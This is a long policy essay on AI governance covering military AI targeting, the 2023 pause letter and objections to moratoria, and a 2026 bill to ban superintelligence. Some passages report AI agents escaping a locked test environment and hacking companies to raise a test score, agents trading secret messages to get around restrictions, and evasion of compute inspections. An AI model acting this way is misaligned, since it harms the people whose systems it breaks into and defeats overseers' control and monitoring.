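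The expert group's definition would almost certainly not cover Maven as officials have described it, because the software can help identify and select a target but a person decides whether to attack. Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons might therefore not have made the strike illegal. The deleted rule on reviewing targets chosen by AI was more relevant to the strike, but merely requiring a review might not have saved the school, since an officer can approve a target after a glance.

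To prevent such a strike, a rule would have to specify what the review involves. It might require a recent image of the building, a separate check against lists of schools and hospitals, and enough time to do both. The 2025 draft did call on states to reduce "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, but only for autonomous weapons. *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Cusimano Love, 2026) quotes Pope Leo XIV's requirement in *Magnifica humanitas* that force remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". That requirement would fit systems like Maven better than the Geneva definition does.

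### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, and that a person makes the final decision.

Just before the war, Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no plans for either prohibited use, but that Congress and the military, rather than a supplier,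 should set the limits.

The Pentagon's complaint has some merit, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to discuss a contract. But a company may ordinarily refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the customer can buy from somebody else. The government went further on 27 February, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

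Anthropic sued, claiming among other things that the government was punishing it for its public statements. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, suspended the measures while the case continued. She found that the company was likely to prove illegal retaliation under the First Amendment. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation made under a different law. It gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers in wartime than to one company's financial losses. Neither court decided whether a supplier may limit how a military uses its model.

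Anthropic's limit on weapons had the same gap as the Geneva definition, because it did not stop officers from using Claude to suggest targets that a person then approved. It also applied to only one supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

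That policy may soon change. Tan reports that Trump signed a memorandum in June giving the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The directive contains safeguards similar to some that American diplomats removed in Geneva. By late September the Pentagon had not published the new version.

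## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and the arguments against moratoria

A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave companies free to build more powerful AI for every other purpose. In March 2023 an open letter asked them to stop for at least six months. No leading company agreed, but the letter started a long argument about whether an AI moratorium could work. Opponents have relied mainly on six objections, some of which apply to any halt and others only to one that is short, voluntary or confined to a single country.

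### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, eight days earlier. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every important developer. If companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

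The letter asked laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also asked for new regulators, independent audits and ways to track large pools of computing power. It did not ask companies to withdraw existing products or to stop AI research in general.

Nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) therefore suggested limiting the total computation in a training run, with a limit that only a few developers could then exceed. Kahn (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would check compliance.

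The institute's website lists 31,810 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the text. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. The institute admitted that people had added false names to the early list.

No laboratory announced a pause. In May 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company was still training its next model, Gemini (AIwire, 2023). Musk announced xAI in July. Google released Gemini in December and said that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. In *The Pause Letter*, written for the Future of Life Institute a year after its appeal, Aguirre (2024) concluded that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

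OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked, though perhaps by accident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that it was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Marcus points out in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that GPT-5 was nearly the only project the letter would have stopped. But Altman gave no reason, and OpenAI may just have been between large training runs, which is different from agreeing to a verifiable pause.

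Some critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reports that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" and said it had cost the organisers credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. These complaints are about the letter and its tactics, unlike the six objections, which are about the policy itself.

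### Rivals would carry on

The most common objection is that developers who stop will fall behind those who don't. In the Brookings commentary on the letter, John Villasenor applied this objection to countries. He argued that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, so foreign companies and governments would keep building large models, and the United States would lose expertise and jobs.

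In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", stating that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both held back, but each gains by pressing ahead whatever the other does.

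The comparison may not be exact. A company that thinks a rushed system could escape its control has much less to gain from racing a rival that has stopped, because it would be among the victims if it did. Such a company might gladly stop if it could be sure that the others would too. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. That is easy to say while nobody expects the others to follow. But if leaders like Hassabis mean it, they still need a reason to trust each other, which inspections could partly provide.

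The best defence of a halt in one country is that it could end before others caught up. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for them to do so. In August 2026 *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, put the American lead over China at about four to eight months. The project is a non-profit that forecasts AI development and favours slowing it. It thinks China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, partly by training their own models on the answers, and they use methods that American researchers discovered. Once they had matched the American models, they would have nothing left to copy. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, questions the need for global coordination on similar grounds.

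The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race ahead, China might steal a superhuman model soon after they build it, so slowing down and improving security could even lengthen the American lead.

That estimate of a year is rough, and it comes from people who want a slowdown. If it is right, the United States could stay ahead after a six-month pause but not after a three-year one. The historian Niall Ferguson is less hopeful about acting alone. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, he sees one race among a few companies and another between the United States and China, and he thinks Washington leaves the companies alone largely because of the race with China. In his view, an agreement with China must come before any real control of the companies.

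Events in 2026 gave each side some support. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI therefore slowed down without waiting for a rival, contrary to the simplest version of the objection, which is that no company will do so. Anthropic later delayed a training run. But both companies kept developing AI, and such delays are much smaller than the pause the 2023 letter called for.

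In September the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to agree immediately on a common pace, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Such a voluntary agreement poses a legal problem because American antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to produce less. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties.

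The objection about rivals is therefore very strong against a long halt by one company or one country and fairly weak against a short one. It would not apply to an international halt that every major developer observed.

### Chips would pile up

A pause could also make AI progress more sudden. Factories would keep making chips while developers could not train larger models, and developers could use all the extra chips at once when the pause ended. A model might then gain abilities in a few weeks that would otherwise have taken a year or more to arrive, leaving little time to notice a problem in a weaker version. Some supporters of a slowdown accept this, including the AI Futures Project, which calls unused computing power "dry tinder".

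The size of the jump depends mainly on the length of the halt. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, it will be about 2.5 times as large after a one-year halt and 16 times as large after a three-year halt. A developer that used 100,000 chips for its largest model before a three-year halt could use the equivalent of 1.6 million afterwards.

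A government could reduce the jump by limiting chips as well as training. Suppose chip sales stayed at today's level instead of growing. Given the present growth rate, a year of sales at that level equals about 92% of the capacity already installed, so total capacity would be 1.9 times today's after one year and 3.8 times after three, assuming nobody retires old chips.

| Length of halt | Chip sales keep growing | Chip sales stay at today's level | No new chips |
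|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | No change |
| 12 months | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | No change |
| 36 months | 16 times | 3.8 times | No change |

A cap on chip sales matters little for a six-month pause but a great deal for a three-year one. It would also be expensive, because companies use the same chips to run existing AI services and would have fewer available to serve customers.

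The other remedy is to lift the limit in steps. After a 12-month halt, a regulator could let the largest permitted training run grow at twice the normal rate, doubling every four and a half months. Catching up at twice the normal rate takes as long as the halt, so developers would rejoin the old trend after another 12 months, without a sudden jump on the first day. If the regulator allowed only the normal rate, developers would stay a year behind the old trend permanently.

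Releasing chips in steps works only if somebody can still enforce the steps. If a treaty collapsed in a dispute, all the chips would become available at once, and a large stock of them would give each side reason to fear that the other was about to leave. The AI Futures Project has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, for a long international agreement. It considers this less important for a halt in one country, which could not last long.

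Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of chips, because developers have put more chips and more time into their largest runs. At that pace, a 2.5-fold jump takes about seven months and a 16-fold jump about 21 months. After a one-year halt, developers would therefore have less powerful systems than if they had never stopped, unless they put a much larger share of their chips into training.

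But a halt that covers only large training runs would not stop researchers from finding better training methods, and those gains would accumulate too. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, the effective jump would be five times instead of 2.5 after one year, and 128 times instead of 16 after three.

The problem was moderate for the six-month pause that the letter proposed. Computing capacity added per quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, so developers might have had 2.4 times as much after six months. The objection is much more serious for a halt of several years that does not restrict chip production.

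### Safety researchers need the newest models

Opponents also argue that a pause would hold back safety research. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, improved a great deal once researchers had capable language models to experiment on. Before about 2020 they had to rely mostly on theory and toy examples, and much of that work has had little influence on how companies train models today. If researchers could study nothing newer than GPT-4, they might repeat the mistake of guessing about systems that did not yet exist.

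Results from 2026 show that researchers can learn a lot from older and smaller models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older versions of Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception, in small open models. But this result also partly supports opponents of a pause, because the research depended on capable AI agents, whose best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

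Other failures appeared only in newer systems. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Axios reported that they did this to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI later found it had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. Researchers could hardly have studied a break-in like this in GPT-4, which was not capable of one.

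That evidence counts against a halt in 2023 more than against a halt now. A pause wouldn't take away existing models. Altman has said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", so safety researchers have plenty of unsolved failures to work on and may need time more than they need a more capable model. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, because stopping for a year at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up alignment researchers, and now thinks six extra months "might decide how this goes".

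The AI Futures Project likewise expects a delay to be most useful late in the process, when the risks are greatest and AI can do more of the safety work. Its members disagree about whether strong limits would do good today. They worry that a government that waits for the ideal moment might change its mind, or recognise the moment only after companies have passed it.

Some alignment research requires training new models. A rule against very large training runs would leave most of that work legal, but a complete halt would stop it. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving a share of each company's computing power, eventually perhaps 25%, for safety research whose code and results the company must usually publish. Regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Under this plan they would not have to, because a company that secretly used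 its share to improve its products would have to give the improvements to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which might make the results less applicable to their real products.

### What inspectors could and could not see

Villasenor also doubted that anyone could enforce a moratorium. The government would not raid companies on suspicion of unauthorised training, he wrote, and it lacks the staff and technology to check them all. It would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, without a complete list of whom to ask. He contrasted nuclear weapons, which require rare materials such as uranium, with AI, which requires data and computing power that are easy to obtain and have countless legal uses. Without a whistleblower, he thought, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect".

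This is too pessimistic about the largest models. One data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and cost about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI tracks the owners and approximate capacity of the biggest sites from outside, and governments have much better sources, so a country could hardly hide a whole programme of building such sites.

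Satellite pictures and electricity bills can show that a site exists and is running. Sales records can show who bought the chips, although the buyer may resell or smuggle them. But an inspector who knows where the chips are does not know whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, since the same chips can do both.

To learn more, inspectors need access to the site. The AI Futures Project suggests devices called network taps, which record traffic between the chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while far fewer chips can answer a customer's question. Inspectors might therefore recognise a large training run from the traffic without reading anyone's conversations. Engineers might instead limit the connections between chips so that the site could not easily carry out a large training run.

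Companies could still get around this. In one common kind of training, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, and the developer uses the successful attempts to improve it. These attempts look much like ordinary customer use, so a company could pay an outside firm to run them during the halt, buy the graded results, and train on them later. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. It also wants auditors inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. The law would have to guarantee that access, because a company that admits auditors voluntarily could shut them out when a finding would cost it money.

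Shutting down most AI chips is easier to verify than stopping only the training of new models. Two countries that agree to a broad shutdown can check each other's electricity use and the heat from their data centres. They would need inspectors, network taps and a good deal of trust to verify that chips still serving customers were not also being used for training. The AI Futures Project thinks governments that had made no preparations might have to shut down most of their chips for a while, which would do enormous harm to everyone who relies on AI. Even then, neither side could be sure that the other had declared all its chips.

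Secret training also becomes easier over time. In an older forecast, the think tank CNAS expected the cost of training a model to a given level of ability to fall about 1,000-fold in five years, because of better chips and methods. A training run that costs $100 million would then cost $100,000. A limit fixed at a level of ability that only a few giant companies can reach today would later cover thousands of small firms and universities, while one fixed at an amount of computation would gradually permit the models it was meant to stop.

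A limit on training computation also does not cover improvements made after training. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers increasingly improve their systems by using more computation for each answer a finished model gives. A company could therefore get better results from an existing model during a halt without starting a forbidden training run.

People on both sides of the pause debate agree that the tools for controlling AI development are not ready. In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* quoted the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". Almost three years later, the signed statement "Pacing the Frontier" said that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to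 control the pace of AI. Researchers at the think tank IFP have since recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare methods of verification.

Enforcement is a problem for every halt, including an international one, where inspectors would have to deal with governments. Enforcing a halt of about a year that covers only the largest models seems difficult but not impossible. Villasenor may turn out to be right about a halt of several decades.

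### A pause that never ends

A temporary moratorium may be extended. Villasenor predicted that as the six months ran out, some people would want an extension, others would want to lift the moratorium, and others would want different rules. Companies could not plan hiring or investment in the meantime. Other opponents expect an extension by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe.

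Some temporary moratoria have ended, while others have lasted longer than planned. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany ordered its oldest reactors shut for three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last nuclear plant in 2023. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA mostly ended within a year, but the recent American suspension of virus research has outlasted the policy that was supposed to end it.

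Opponents of the 2023 letter had some reason to worry that a six-month pause would be extended. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, conceded in its FAQ that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". In 2025 the institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. That statement has over 134,000 signatures and sets no end date. This history doesn't show that a six-month law would have become permanent, but it does show that some of the people asking for a short pause would later have asked for a longer one.

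Supporters of a moratorium can reply that a legislature can write an expiry date into the law and require a new vote to extend it. That helps with a short pause but much less with a halt meant to last until AI is safe, because someone then has to decide what counts as safe enough.

Under one proposal from the AI Futures Project, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and a company could continue only if its risk of causing an existential catastrophe was below 1% a month. The project admits that this limit is enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. It also thinks companies might find even 1% extremely difficult to achieve. Any limit that companies could meet might therefore frighten almost everyone else, and the halt might last indefinitely if lifting it depended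 on a limit strict enough to reassure the public.

A permanent halt would also deny people any benefits of more advanced AI that they couldn't get some other way. Villasenor mentioned drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting, education and cheaper legal help. A six-month pause would delay such benefits by about six months, which matters to someone who is ill but is still a limited harm.

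Aguirre argued in 2024 that society could gain most of the benefits of advanced AI from narrower, more controllable systems built for specific purposes. That looks less convincing now, because some of the most useful abilities have come from general models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades. Finding such flaws helps programmers fix them but also helps attackers exploit them, so the example supports both the case for advanced AI and the case for slowing it down.

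The fear that a pause would become permanent is connected with the falling cost of training. To keep a halt going for decades, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers and perhaps restrict research on better training methods. Some opponents think only a worldwide police state could do this. That is a serious objection to an indefinite ban, but it has little force against a one-year halt.

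### Authority and free speech

Villasenor's legal objection was that no American agency had clear authority to order a moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, protects consumers from deceptive practices and preserves competition, so he argued that it would be odd for it to make competitors stop and restart their work together. Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, but he noted that this power also has limits.

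Since then, the government has found ways to restrict AI without a new law. In the summer of 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of another, as Fortune (2026) reports. These measures concerned who could use finished models, so it doesn't follow that officials could order a company to stop training a model it keeps to itself.

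The AI Futures Project believes that the government could already make American companies slow down, although some of its proposals might need Congress. One reader strongly disagreed in a comment on its website. The reader argued that officials would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, and that the Supreme Court had recently interpreted the emergency powers narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a case about tariffs. Governments have used the Defense Production Act to get factories to produce more, so an order to compute less would be the opposite of its past use. The reader expected a new law and its rules to take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

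The doubt about existing powers seems justified, and it is a good reason to prepare a bill before an emergency. But it is an objection only to a halt by presidential order, and doesn't apply to one that Congress enacts, to voluntary agreements or to other countries. China, for instance, already requires companies to get official approval before they offer chatbots to the public. Aguirre told Axios this was proof that governments can slow the release of AI if they want to.

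Villasenor's untested First Amendment argument about training data would also apply to Congress. But a limit on the amount of computation would be fairly easy to defend, because it applies regardless of the content of the training data. A moratorium with exceptions for models that express approved values would be much harder to defend.

Some of the safeguards could raise free-speech problems. The AI Futures Project's plan to make companies publish their safety research would force them to disclose computer code, which American appeals courts have treated as expression. The government can require some commercial disclosures, such as warnings and financial reports, but a duty to publish whole research programmes would go much further. A company could plausibly challenge that duty even if it had no case against the halt itself.

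### Short halts and long ones

Answering one of these objections tends to strengthen another. Supporters can address the objection about rivals by making a halt international, but an international halt is harder to verify and takes longer to negotiate. They can reduce the jump when the halt ends by limiting chips, but that adds to the cost. A fixed end date makes a permanent halt less likely, but gives companies a reason to keep buying chips and prepare for the halt to end.

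A short halt in the United States alone avoids the worst of the problems with chips and permanence, and might leave the country ahead of China. But it gains very little time. The AI Futures Project thinks limits in one country could gain at most about a year. Researchers might use that year well if they already knew which failures they wanted to fix, had the computing power ready, and did not spend the first six months arguing about what counts as a frontier model.

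An international agreement could delay superintelligence by years or even decades. The AI Futures Project's long-term plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay it until 2040 through slower research, more openness and a wider distribution of power among companies and countries. If computing capacity kept doubling every nine months until then, it would double about 18 times and grow more than 250,000-fold. No economy could sustain that rate, but the potential for growth is large enough that a plan of that length has to cover chips as well as training. It would also need inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing trusted, and neither government has yet agreed to admit them.

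## The proposal to outlaw superintelligence in the United States

The organisers of the 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 they asked for a prohibition on superintelligence with no end date, and in September 2026 two members of Congress turned that idea into a bill. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence permanently, pause work on many weaker systems, and create a federal department to decide who may build advanced AI afterwards. The bill has little chance of passing soon, and its definition of what it forbids would probably cover AI that companies already use.

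### The 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Because it includes conditions for ending the prohibition, the proposal is strictly a moratorium, but nobody knows whether those conditions can ever be met.

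A short introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed every doctor and programmer but negotiated no better than an average diplomat might not meet that very high standard.

Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed, as they had in 2023. Other signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The signatories had so little else in common that they probably could not have agreed on a longer text. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

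Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that nobody could show superintelligence to be safe without building it somewhere. He feared that a prohibition would end with governments building it themselves, under a monopoly. Supporters can reply that regulators approve a nuclear reactor's design before construction begins. But engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave, and nobody can yet do that for a large AI model, which makes the first condition very hard to meet.

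The statement also leaves open who would declare that a consensus exists. AI researchers disagree about basic questions, including whether present methods can lead to superintelligence, so the answer would depend largely on whom a government asked. Public support, the second condition, is easier to measure. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, and only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. But the statement does not specify whose support counts, and people in other countries would also live with the result.

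### How the idea reached Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont first tried to slow AI down in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety. The text, published by Sanders's office, quotes predictions by industry leaders, including one by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that most white-collar work will soon be fully automated.

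On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that targets the models themselves. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

The sponsors based their case mainly on events of that summer. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. It also says that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages while getting around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

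The sponsors also quote the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" if a system became too dangerous to operate safely, OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would pause scaling up its models or delay releasing them. According to the sponsors, none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some work in August. Still, each company decides when its promise applies, and the sponsors have good reason to doubt that a company will interpret it strictly when doing so would cost billions.

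Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be taking that gamble. Jonas made much the same argument about gambling with humanity's existence.

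### Two definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definitions in the 20 days between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, defined superintelligence in two ways. One was AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The other was AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

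Most researchers call a system that merely matches people artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI released its model Astra on the same day, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the sponsors' proposal would ban Astra.

The bill they introduced on 23 September sets a higher threshold. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill covers a system that meets either of two definitions: it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

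Changing "match" to "beat" improved the definition, but "most" is still far weaker than the statement's "essentially all". Suppose an evaluator gives an AI model 100 tasks, and it beats a typical office worker on 70, the average professional in the field on 45, and the best living expert on 10. The model counts as superintelligent when compared with office workers, but not with the other two groups. The result also depends on which tasks the evaluator chooses, so replacing 20 programming problems with 20 household repairs could reverse it without any change in the model.

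### The pause and the new department

The bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The first summary included the pause but not this threshold.

That figure is lower than the bill's rhetoric about the most powerful systems suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the 2023 letter would have allowed training runs twice as large as the ones this bill would stop. A modern AI chip can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days. At $2 an hour for each chip, the run would cost about $14 million, which many companies that nobody considers AI leaders can afford. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure for the much milder purpose of identifying general-purpose models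 whose developers must meet extra safety duties.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. These conditions are easier to meet than scientific consensus, because the government can meet them without learning anything new about AI. "Fully staffed" is an odd requirement, though, since large federal departments always have vacancies. The end date would also depend on politics. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by approving a few weak rules. A halt that ends only when officials issue rules can also run longer than planned, as the recent American suspension of virus research did when it outlasted its own deadline for guidance.

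After the pause, according to Stan, companies would need a charter from the department to make or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of scientific and technical advisers would assist the department, which would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

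The bill therefore combines a ban on developing superintelligence, a moratorium on systems above the computing limit, and a licensing scheme for those systems once the moratorium ends. Only the moratorium has a condition for ending, so Congress would have to repeal the ban to allow superintelligence, even if every scientist and voter came to support building it.

A person who violates the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The first summary compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also included a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company.

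### The precursor traits

The bill's most immediate effect may come from its ban on what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. Del Schlangen writes in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and using the system only inside a company would count as deploying it.

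Five of the six are the capacity to speed up or automate AI research, to hack into computers, to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In their first announcement, the sponsors also said the ban would cover the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

The sponsors' first summary was less drastic. It would have had the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that companies could keep their systems once they had fixed them. An outright ban on possessing such a system leaves companies no obvious time to fix it.

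### Testing Claude against the bill

Anthropic's Claude, as it stood in August 2026, shows how differently these rules would work in practice.

Whether Claude was superintelligent under the first definition depends on which tasks and people are chosen for the comparison. It was already better than most people at programming, mathematics and recalling facts, but worse at many jobs that require weeks of judgement or understanding pictures well. A prosecutor could probably find an expert to testify either way, which is a serious problem for a law that carries a 20-year sentence.

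Claude probably did not meet the second definition, because breaking into a few companies' systems falls far short of disempowering humanity. Nobody can safely test a model's full ability to disempower humanity, so evaluators would have to test for parts of it, such as whether the model can copy itself to another computer or obtain money. They would then have to guess how those parts might work together.

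The computing limit is much simpler. Anthropic doesn't publish how many operations it uses to train its models, but its leading ones almost certainly took more than 10^25, and the pause would stop the company from training their successors.

The traits listed in the bill would cause Anthropic the most trouble. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The bill's wording is "automate or greatly accelerate", and Anthropic's lawyers could argue that work is not automated if people still lead 74% of it.

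It is harder to say whether Claude "greatly" accelerates research. Suppose the 26% measures working time, Claude finishes its share instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. A 100-day project would then take 74 days, so research would go about 35% faster. That calculation ignores Claude's help with the work that people lead. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If METR is right, AI raised the rate of progress by more than half, which most juries would probably consider great.

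Even if Anthropic won that argument, it would lose on hacking, because it has admitted that Claude broke into outside systems. Deception is about as common. Researchers have found it even in small open models, and any chatbot that can play a bluffing game can deceive people in some sense. The weapons trait depends on whether "system" means the model alone or the product with its safety filters, which can block answers the model would otherwise give.

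Claude therefore might not be superintelligent under the bill, but Anthropic would very likely be breaking the law by possessing it. The two definitions of superintelligence would hardly matter, because developers would violate the ban on traits long before building anything that met either one.

### Today's AI and tomorrow's

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill punishes people for what a system might become rather than for any harm it has done. This objection is weak as a general principle, because a law that applies only after an irreversible harm comes too late. Governments already restrict some chemicals because criminals can turn them into drugs or explosives, and Britain punishes mere possession of tools that generate child abuse images.

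His argument is stronger when it relies on the sponsors' own words. In their September press release, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits, so by the sponsors' account the bill would make the leading companies' current models illegal. Schlangen's description doesn't limit the rule to large models, so it might also apply to a hobbyist who has downloaded a small open-weight model that is good at finding security flaws.

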